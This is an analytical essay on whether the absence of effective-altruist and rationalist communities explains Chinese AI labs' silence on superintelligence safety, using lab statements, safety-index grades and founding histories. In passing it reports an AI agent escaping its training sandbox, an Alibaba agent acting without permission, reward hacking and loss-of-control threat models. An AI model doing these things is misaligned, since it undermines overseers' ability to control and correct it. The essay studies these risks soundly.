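# Does the absence of existential-risk communities in China explain why its AI labs say little about superintelligence safety?

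## What does the missing-community explanation claim?

Western companies that build advanced AI talk publicly about the possibility that their systems will one day escape human control, and Chinese companies talk about it far less. According to the missing-community explanation, this difference comes from two small movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community, which worried about dangerous AI well before chatbots were a business. On this view, Western labs discuss the risk because people from these movements helped to found, fund and staff them. The movements barely exist in Chinese tech, which would explain why Chinese labs say little.

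### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. People use these terms loosely. For example, *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, describes the leading companies' goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can, which is a higher bar than the definition of AGI given here. The gap between AGI and superintelligence matters for the Chinese case because a company can aim for AGI without expecting or planning for superintelligence. Many researchers think the gap would close quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research.

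An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The route to such a catastrophe that Western labs focus on most is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Lesser failures already happen. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped its training sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. People could still stop that agent, so the escape was not a loss of control in the sense used here. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, so that nobody has to rely on stopping it.

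### The two movements

Effective altruism began around 2010 in Britain and the United States, among philosophers and donors who wanted evidence about which charities did the most good for the money. The movement focused on global poverty at first. Some members then reasoned that if future people count too, preventing extinction may matter more than almost anything else, and that AI was one of the more likely causes of extinction. Donors who accepted this argument paid for research institutes, fellowships and student groups. Members call this field-building, meaning deliberate efforts to recruit, train and fund people for a new area of work. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to stop them, and too willing to let AI inherit the future.

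The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for essays on clear reasoning. Yudkowsky had already co-founded the institute now called MIRI, so the community discussed the dangers of AI from the start. MIRI's researchers expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Many rationalists live in the San Francisco Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and they argue about the labs. In November 2026 Scott Alexander, probably the community's best-known blogger, opposed SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the idea that worried lab employees should quit at once and warn the world. His alternative was for the more careful companies to race ahead to gain time for safety work. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum who has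 admired Alexander since his teens, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is much the same as plain racing.

Effective altruists and rationalists overlap a good deal. Together with the institutes and funders close to them they make up the existential-risk communities.

### The labs, and a week of Western talk

A lab, in this context, is a company that trains its own large AI models. The Western labs in the comparison are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI some way behind in how much they publish about safety. The main Chinese ones are:

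- DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou
- Alibaba, the e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models
- Moonshot, the start-up that makes Kimi
- Zhipu, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat
- ByteDance, the company behind Douyin and TikTok
- MiniMax, a start-up in Shanghai

A recent exchange between two Western labs illustrates what Chinese labs are not saying. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, presents human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to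 show that it has enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make."

Any such limit needs a measure, and theirs is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability *p* to each next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average of −log *p* over the tokens that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure the week before and published the company's own scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes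 Pachocki's admission that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, a drawback he thought worth accepting.

The proposal has large gaps. As Constantin pointed out, it does not specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He was worried about recursive self-improvement "without human oversight", which he said labs must avoid given their uncertainty about alignment. He praised loss as a research tool but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that any complete scheme would have to make up for them. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning,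 the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. A lab under a cap on loss alone could keep making its models more capable by putting more effort into that stage.

So two competitors shared sensitive data with each other and argued over how to limit superintelligence, but neither disputed that it might need limiting. Their employees are blunter. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces posts by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and by Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon also wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly". Talking about safety is therefore not proof that a lab acts safely, and a lab that says little might in principle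 be careful.

Lab silence therefore means only that a company makes no public statements and publishes no plans about keeping superintelligence safe. Publishing a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for testing a company's strongest models and acting when they prove dangerous, would break the silence, at least if the rules cover loss of control. General talk of "AI safety" would not, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ in fundamental ways.

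Statements of ambition don't count as discussion of superintelligence safety either. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) collected Chinese statements from the same month as the OpenAI proposal and found that the heads of Chinese labs discuss recursive self-improvement quite freely. Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the loop "a very plain idea". Their tone is rather different from that of Kaplan, who wants the same technology kept under oversight.

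### Three versions of the claim

People have blamed the thinness of Chinese AI safety on missing people and institutions at least since Lao Mein (2023), in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. The claim comes in three strengths:

1. **Weak.** Western labs' talk about superintelligence safety depended on the existential-risk communities.
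2. **Middle.** The weak version is true, and the absence of these communities from Chinese tech is one cause of Chinese lab silence.
3. **Strong.** The middle version is true, and the absence explains more of the silence than politics or regulation does.

Each version includes the one before it, so evidence against the weak version counts against all three, while evidence for it does little to support the other two. It is quite possible that effective altruists taught OpenAI and Anthropic to talk about superintelligence safety and that Chinese labs say little about it for an unrelated reason.

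### What would count for or against each

The weak version is a claim about history. If it holds, the labs that talk most about superintelligence safety should have founders, early funders or safety staff who came from existential-risk communities. Those labs should have started talking about it after those people arrived, and Western companies with fewer such ties should say less. Science fiction is another possible source of the talk. Jordan Schneider, editor of the newsletter ChinaTalk, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that the people building AI in the West took their ideas from the science fiction they read when young, such as Iain M. Banks's novels. This seems to explain their ambition better than their fear, since the stories Schneider had in mind are about utopia.

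"Depended" could mean that the communities were necessary to start the talk, or that they are still necessary to keep it going. By late 2026 labs were prompting one another to talk about the subject. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that companies "pace the frontier". Catherine Thorbecke called the phrase "incredibly hollow" in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), but it won over both Altman and Musk. Pachocki's essay and Kaplan's reply came out of the same conversation. If talk now spreads from company to company like this, a believer in the middle version has to explain why Chinese labs, which follow American ones closely in so much else, don't follow them in this. That believer would have to argue that a lab joins in only if people inside it, or close to it, already care.

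That answer can be tested outside China. **If the middle version is right, companies in other countries without ties to the communities should be quiet too**, even where there is no censorship. Finding that they talk about superintelligence safety would count against the explanation. Their silence would support it, but less than it seems to, because most of those companies also trail the leading American labs, and trailing might be enough to cause silence. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another of Thompson's interviewees, thinks Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. If this commercial explanation is right, any follower would be quiet, with or without effective altruists, and a Chinese lab that took the lead would have to start talking.

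The middle version can also be tested over time. If it is right, Chinese labs should say more about superintelligence safety as the communities grow, and the labs with the most staff from those communities should do so first. Some growth may be under way. alkjash's *On Social Reality in China* (2026) lists several recent projects that bring rationalist writing and AI safety to Chinese readers, though most of the essay discusses cultural differences that could get in their way. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that AI doomsday warnings feel remote and "distinctly Western" to many in China. If Chinese engineers encounter these ideas and are not persuaded, something other than a missing community must explain why their labs say little.

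The strong version makes a comparison, so it also needs evidence on politics. **If politics is the main cause, lab speech should follow official signals**, whatever happens to the communities. Labs should be quiet when the government is hostile to the subject and speak up once it gives permission, probably in the government's vocabulary. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek researcher who breaks off a thought about AI and communism in case it does not clear the censors, so the fear of saying the wrong thing is real. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that AI safety has to become a domestic priority for Chinese policymakers instead of a foreign demand, much as climate change did after a turning point in the late 2000s. If Chan is right, a community with visible foreign ties might even make labs more wary of the subject. If regulation is the main cause,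 labs should publish what regulators require, and frontier safety frameworks should appear when a rule requires them.

China's official statements on AI risk have shifted recently. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering", while Xi Jinping said that AI must stay under human control. Then in mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by jacquesthibs, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

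The translation projects and the *Qiushi* article arrived within months of each other, so if Chinese labs begin to discuss superintelligence safety in 2027, supporters of both explanations will cite it as evidence. The speed of the change should help to tell the two apart, because a community takes years to put people into companies, whereas a political signal can affect every lab at once, within weeks. A sudden change in official phrasing across the labs would point to politics. A slow change that began at one or two labs, among staff who had been reading LessWrong in translation, would be much better evidence for the strong version of the missing-community explanation.

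## How silent are Chinese labs about superintelligence safety?

A lab can be silent about superintelligence by avoiding the subject, by discussing how to build it but not what might go wrong, or by admitting the dangers without publishing a plan for dealing with them. The leaders of Chinese labs talk fairly freely about building very capable AI but seldom about losing control of it. One exception is the head of Zhipu, who signed a call to ban superintelligence that no head of a leading Western lab signed. None of the three Chinese companies that outsiders have examined most closely has published a plan for dealing with the dangers.

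Whether a lab says it wants to build superintelligence is relevant, because a company with no interest in superintelligence would have an obvious reason to say nothing about its safety. But stating that ambition doesn't count as discussing safety.

### Talk of ambition

The clearest recent examples are Zhipu's hope for a model that trains itself and the Tencent scientist's remark on recursive self-improvement. Both are from November 2026, and neither is a warning.

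Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, so his views are harder to judge. He talked about building AGI at an investor meeting in May 2026, which outsiders know only because of a leak. The leak is decent evidence that DeepSeek wants to build AGI, but it isn't a public statement by the company, and AGI is a lower target than superintelligence.

Whatever keeps these three companies quiet about the dangers, it isn't shyness about the technology.

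### Talk of danger

Warnings are rarer. The strongest is the signature of Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, on an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) tallies the signatories at eight companies. Zhang was the only leader of any of the eight to sign, though six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI also signed. The institute found no signatories at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

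The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies, credits both Zhang and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, with acknowledging the need to prepare for existential risks and to align superintelligent systems. Zhipu's corporate communications don't mention the subject. Thirteen months after Zhang signed the statement, Zhipu was hoping for a model that trains itself, which is roughly the kind of development a signatory should worry about. Western labs' work also conflicts with their warnings, so this is stronger evidence that Zhipu is inconsistent than that its leaders haven't spoken up.

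The institute's researchers found no discussion of extreme risks by DeepSeek or its leaders, including Liang, in evidence up to 3 June 2026. DeepSeek's head of AI governance did speak about ethical guardrails at a conference in September 2025. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a state-backed technology conference that he was optimistic about AI itself but pessimistic about its effect on society, because an end to human work would "shake society to its core". The danger he described was mass unemployment caused by AI that works as intended, not a loss of control over AI.

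Liang's own silence is weak evidence of what he believes. Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval.

Alibaba's leaders rarely mention extreme risks either, but its engineers and researchers have been more forthcoming. Reviewers for the Index praised the company for disclosing its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour more openly than its peers, and thought it had properly handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. In January 2025 researchers at DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, published a paper on superalignment, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, summarises the method in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*. Two strong models debate each other, and a weaker model learns from the debate how to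 judge them. The weaker model can then give better feedback while the strong model trains. In experiments like this one, the weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a future superintelligence.

At least some people at Alibaba think about superintelligence safety, and the company does not stop them from publishing on it. But a technical paper is not company policy, and few outsiders would notice it. The silence is mostly among executives and in official documents.

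### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the most detailed comparison of what Chinese and Western labs disclose. Its fourth edition came out in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to respond. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not, and neither did xAI or the French company Mistral.

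Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew best. They graded against fixed standards instead of ranking the companies, and they could decide which indicators in a domain mattered most. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall score, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Zhipu appears under its international name, Z.ai.

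| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| **Zhipu (Z.ai)** | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
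| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| **DeepSeek** | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three Chinese companies' grades average 0.74, about the same as the 0.77 average for Meta, xAI and Mistral. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32. On existential safety, the domain closest to the question here, six of the nine companies failed, three Chinese and three Western. The big gap in the grades is therefore between three Western labs and the other six companies, so an explanation of why Chinese labs say little should also cover why those three say so much.

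The Index's reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for AGI or superintelligence, though they scored these three above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers. By that strict standard, every lab in the world is silent about its plans. Zhipu told the institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but no public one, and pointed to how unsettled the field still is. In the survey, it did endorse the principles that models should reason in ways people can follow and that developers should be careful not to train models to hide their reasoning.

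A less demanding standard is to publish a frontier safety framework, which all five American companies in the Index have done. Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not, and neither has Mistral. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud still earned a D- in that domain because they had signed general commitments and have dedicated safety teams. Zhipu's team has more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules.

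Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some of the difference between American and Chinese labs could therefore disappear without any Chinese lab publishing anything.

The Index has two limits as a measure of Chinese labs' silence. It leaves out Moonshot, Tencent, ByteDance and MiniMax, and the Future of Life Institute, which produces it, is close to the existential-risk communities, so the criteria partly reflect their ideas. The Institute's researchers acknowledge that the leading governance frameworks have no explicit counterpart to the Index's existential safety domain. A company whose staff had never encountered these ideas would probably fail that domain. This would be unfair in a measure of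 how safe a company is, but it matters little for measuring silence, because the lack of such statements is what needs measuring.

### Different rules, different habits

The institute gave its reviewers a briefing on Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American habits. American labs tend to write their own voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese companies more often follow government standards, including drafts that have no legal force yet. Binding Chinese rules require companies to register algorithms, assess security before release and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Recommended standards carry no penalties in themselves, but regulators consult them when deciding whether a company has obeyed the binding rules, so companies treat them as more or less compulsory. According to the briefing, this may partly explain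 why Chinese companies make few voluntary safety commitments.

This defence seems fair for a company that tests its chatbot for the regulator without publishing the results, but it doesn't work well for silence about superintelligence. The same briefing lists no binding law, local rule or technical standard on existential safety that applied in June 2026. It lists only speeches and policy guidance, such as a government-backed framework from September 2025 that calls for preventing any loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival. None of the listed rules therefore led Chinese labs to give regulators the plans that they withheld from the public. The national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI, which DeepSeek helped to draft, doesn't mention frontier risks.

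The reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' grades largely to the regulatory environment rather than to any safety leadership by the companies. They described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" about existential safety.

### Promises

Chinese companies have signed many promises about AI safety. The most demanding came from the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government announced that 16 companies from around the world had made commitments on frontier AI there, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, so their absence was not due to lack of an invitation.

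The Seoul signers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each company would say how it assesses severe risks and at what point they become intolerable, and in the extreme case it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Three days before the Paris summit, the British government added more names to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) reported that the new signers included Chinese companies, among them MiniMax. By that spring, Concordia AI counted three Chinese signers.

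Many more Chinese companies signed a domestic version. The China AI Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, launched its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* on 24 December 2024 with 17 signers. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, MiniMax, ByteDance's cloud company, Baidu, Huawei and two state telecoms groups. Moonshot was not among them.

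The signers made six promises:

- to set up safety teams and manage risks throughout development
- to test models before release
- to protect data
- to secure infrastructure
- to be open about what their models can do and where they fall short
- to do research on frontier safety

Superintelligence does not come up. The closest thing is a line in the research promise about "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

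Singer thought the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese ones, because the two are very similar and some of the wording is identical. But the Seoul commitments are built around red lines, meaning levels of risk at which a company must act, while the Chinese commitments ask companies only to set "realistic safety risk baselines". Singer guesses that red lines looked too restrictive when the government wanted to seem welcoming to AI. The Chinese commitments cover data and infrastructure in more detail and include a clause on open-source models, but a company could keep all six without ever mentioning loss of control of a superintelligence.

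The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, asked the signers to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier safety frameworks and encouraged them to share their own methods of evaluating risk. This counts against the idea that Chinese labs are quiet because they have not heard of such documents, since a state-linked body was pointing them to the best-known examples by early 2025.

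The alliance and its partners reissued the commitments at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation. It is unclear whether DeepSeek signed this version. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously missing, but the Index lists it as a signer. A reader commented that the article was highly misleading. The reader said that the July document was only a work plan that companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they had carried out the original commitments.

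In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese companies on the Seoul list had kept its promises, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Nine months later, the Index still showed no frontier safety framework from Zhipu, which had been on the list for more than two years. The only Chinese framework similar to Western ones came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is a state-backed institute rather than a company.

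### Test results

Companies also publish less ambitious safety documents, which the American research firm SemiAnalysis has counted. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The nine include all seven main Chinese labs, four of which the Index doesn't cover.

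For 31 of the 857 releases (3.6%), the firm found a published safety result it could match to the model. Only nine of those results were available by launch day. For 813 releases, it found no safety disclosure of any kind.

These numbers probably make Chinese labs look worse than they are. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each (857 in total), so most of the models can't be flagships, and a minor variant with no test results counts as much as a company's best model. The companies may also have tested in private. But the count also includes safety results that have nothing to do with superintelligence, such as tests of whether a chatbot gives out dangerous recipes. The number of releases with published results on loss of control therefore can't be higher than the number with published safety results, and may be lower.

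Chinese safety research looks much more active than company disclosure. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites Concordia AI's count of 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. But the research groups are concentrated at universities, so more papers don't necessarily mean that the labs are saying more.

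The companies themselves became more active in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI's briefings in September and October covered Zhipu's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance, and Moonshot's limits on using Kimi for cyberattacks. Staged releases and limits on hacking are mainly meant to prevent misuse. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to score well in training without doing what its makers wanted, is closer to superintelligence safety. Alignment researchers worry about reward hacking in today's agents partly because they expect it to be much more dangerous in a superintelligence. But DeepSeek could have a purely commercial reason to fix it, since customers do not want an agent that cheats.

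## Did Western labs' safety talk grow out of these communities?

Western labs' safety talk largely grew out of the existential-risk communities, though more directly at some labs than at others. Anthropic's founders took up the subject among effective altruists, who also provided much of the company's early funding. OpenAI's founders got much of their reasoning about superintelligence from the existential-risk communities, but little of their early money. DeepMind is the least clear case because Shane Legg, the co-founder who wrote most about the danger, was an AI researcher who both learned from these communities and argued with them.

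The worry about superintelligence is about half a century older than both movements. But the weak version of the missing-community explanation requires only that these communities brought that worry into companies.

### The worry before the communities

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing said in a lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, described the alignment problem in the journal *Science* in 1960. If people can't easily interfere with a machine once it is running, he wrote, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, added the idea of recursive self-improvement in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion", the phrase *Qiushi* used in November 2026.

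Most of the argument existed by 1965, but it had little effect on the people who built AI. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, said in a 2011 phone call (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) that the AI developers he had talked to weren't necessarily aware of the problem. He had first heard of it from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then known, and he thought that pointing it out was by far the institute's most important contribution.

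Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AGI, but it turned to the dangers in 2005, according to *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of the donors and organisations in this field. Together with the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford, it produced most of the early influential articles. Safety researchers still use words from those articles, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI's willingness to let people correct it).

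Siméon Campos runs SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies, so this is partly an insider's history. Still, he and Schiff repeat the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and point out that only a minority of people at the two institutes had a background in technical AI research.

In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, who studied the network from outside, also traced the field of AI safety to effective altruism and the study of existential risk. They found that members used web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions to recruit people and produce knowledge at the same time. Members then took jobs across the tech industry, universities and policy organisations, and brought the ideas with them. The study is good evidence that the network exists and reaches into companies, but it can't show what the companies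 would have said without it. The founding histories are more useful for that question.

### DeepMind

Legg was writing about superintelligence before DeepMind existed. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. On 31 October 2009 he spoke in London to about 50 transhumanists, people who hope technology will let humans overcome their biological limits.

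Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, described the last slide of Legg's presentation. Legg expected that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and that the most promising would get access to the largest supercomputers. He also expected that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for AI that stays safe for people however intelligent it becomes.

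In 2011, within a year of DeepMind's founding, Legg answered a questionnaire about AI risk for LessWrong. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

But he did not accept that researchers should solve safety before building AGI, which was more or less Yudkowsky's programme. Researchers did not yet know how AGI would work, so he thought any abstract theory of how to make it safe would be very shaky. He was also wary of publicity. He thought that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might be panicking in secret and starting an arms race.

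DeepMind's first money came through the same circles. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected AI to improve itself beyond human understanding. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that the talk was a pretext for getting a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event. Campos and Schiff credit Yudkowsky with introducing Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, who was also the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. According to Business Insider, Hassabis got Thiel's attention by talking about chess at a party, and the founders pitched the company the next day. Thiel invested £1.4 million of the first £2 million. Tallinn's fund invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

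Thiel's money is not evidence that he supported caution. He told the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was the Singularity taking too long to arrive. New Statesman (2025) quotes his more recent view that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist". Yudkowsky's introduction therefore helped DeepMind pursue AGI, but it is much less clear that it made the company more careful.

The founders' own concern is clearer in the terms on which they sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014. Hodson's sources described a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave an ethics board control of any AGI the company might create. All three founders reportedly sat on the board. But DeepMind never named its members, and the agreement was still secret when Hodson reported it five years later. The company was also careful about publicity because it did not want the prospect of AGI to scare people.

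For years DeepMind had a founder who ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, and early investors from Yudkowsky's circle, but it said fairly little about that risk in public. It published a frontier safety framework only in May 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. **Concern inside a lab doesn't automatically lead to public statements**, and anyone who had judged DeepMind by its statements would have underestimated its concern.

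The communities gave DeepMind some of its vocabulary and introduced it to its first investor, but they probably weren't the source of Legg's worry about superintelligence. He had studied the theory of superintelligent machines for his doctorate and might well have come to worry about them without LessWrong. TIME reports that he has since led the company's technical safety team for AGI.

### OpenAI

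OpenAI's founders got much of their reasoning about AI risk from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014 after more than a decade of discussion between Bostrom and members of MIRI on mailing lists. That August, Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had said similar things before, but Neuron Makers, an online history of AI, argues that Bostrom gave him a structure and vocabulary for his unease. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and also recommended the book. By the end of that year, Musk, Altman and several others had founded OpenAI.

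Altman later said that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision" to start the company. Alton's *The end is nigh* cites this remark as a sign of Yudkowsky's influence. But in the same post, Altman said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, which is close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted.

Fear of AI wasn't the founders' only motive. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) opens with Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where he argued about AI with Larry Page, then the head of Google. Google already owned DeepMind, and Musk wanted a rival to it. He might have wanted one even if he had never read Bostrom.

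Effective altruist money reached OpenAI after its founding, when its first donors had already pledged $1 billion. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, published its reasons for giving OpenAI $30 million over three years, or 3% of that pledge (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The grant gave Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's director, a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and press for more alignment research.

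Open Philanthropy said openly that it was mainly buying influence. It expected a few companies at the frontier to decide whether anyone could do good safety research. It also expected a leading company's interest to make the subject more respectable and give safety researchers better careers. These expectations, which Open Philanthropy was trying to fulfil, are close to the weak version of the missing-community explanation.

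The title of a blog post from the time, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suggests that some people in the communities thought the price was too high. MIRI, which had worked on the problem for much longer than OpenAI, received an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

OpenAI was talking about safety before Open Philanthropy's grant, so the grant can't have started that talk. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as already sharing its values. It had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, since that might put dangerous systems in the wrong hands, but OpenAI had moved towards Open Philanthropy's view before the grant.

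People still dispute whether the money changed anything. Campos and Schiff report that critics blame it for speeding up OpenAI, and therefore AI in general. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant mainly gave Open Philanthropy a say. If they are right, the money had much less influence than the people did.

Two of those people, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each later led its safety team. In 2016 they and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned a philosophical worry into problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on. One of those problems was reward hacking, which DeepSeek now studies. Campos and Schiff think the paper did much to bring AI safety into mainstream academic research.

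The communities helped start the safety talk at OpenAI, mostly through Bostrom's book, and their members then gave it a technical form. Without them, Musk might still have founded a rival to Google, but its founders would probably have said less about superintelligence.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, then a young physicist, was on the 2011 phone call with Tallinn and Karnofsky. Tallinn put the probability of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the work ahead to defusing a bomb. Amodei was not convinced. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they imagined, and the steps they associated with defusing it might set it off. He thought the idea of "friendly" AI was so vague that it would probably turn out not to apply. Karnofsky was also sceptical. He thought trying to make AGI safe in 2011 was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the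 internet.

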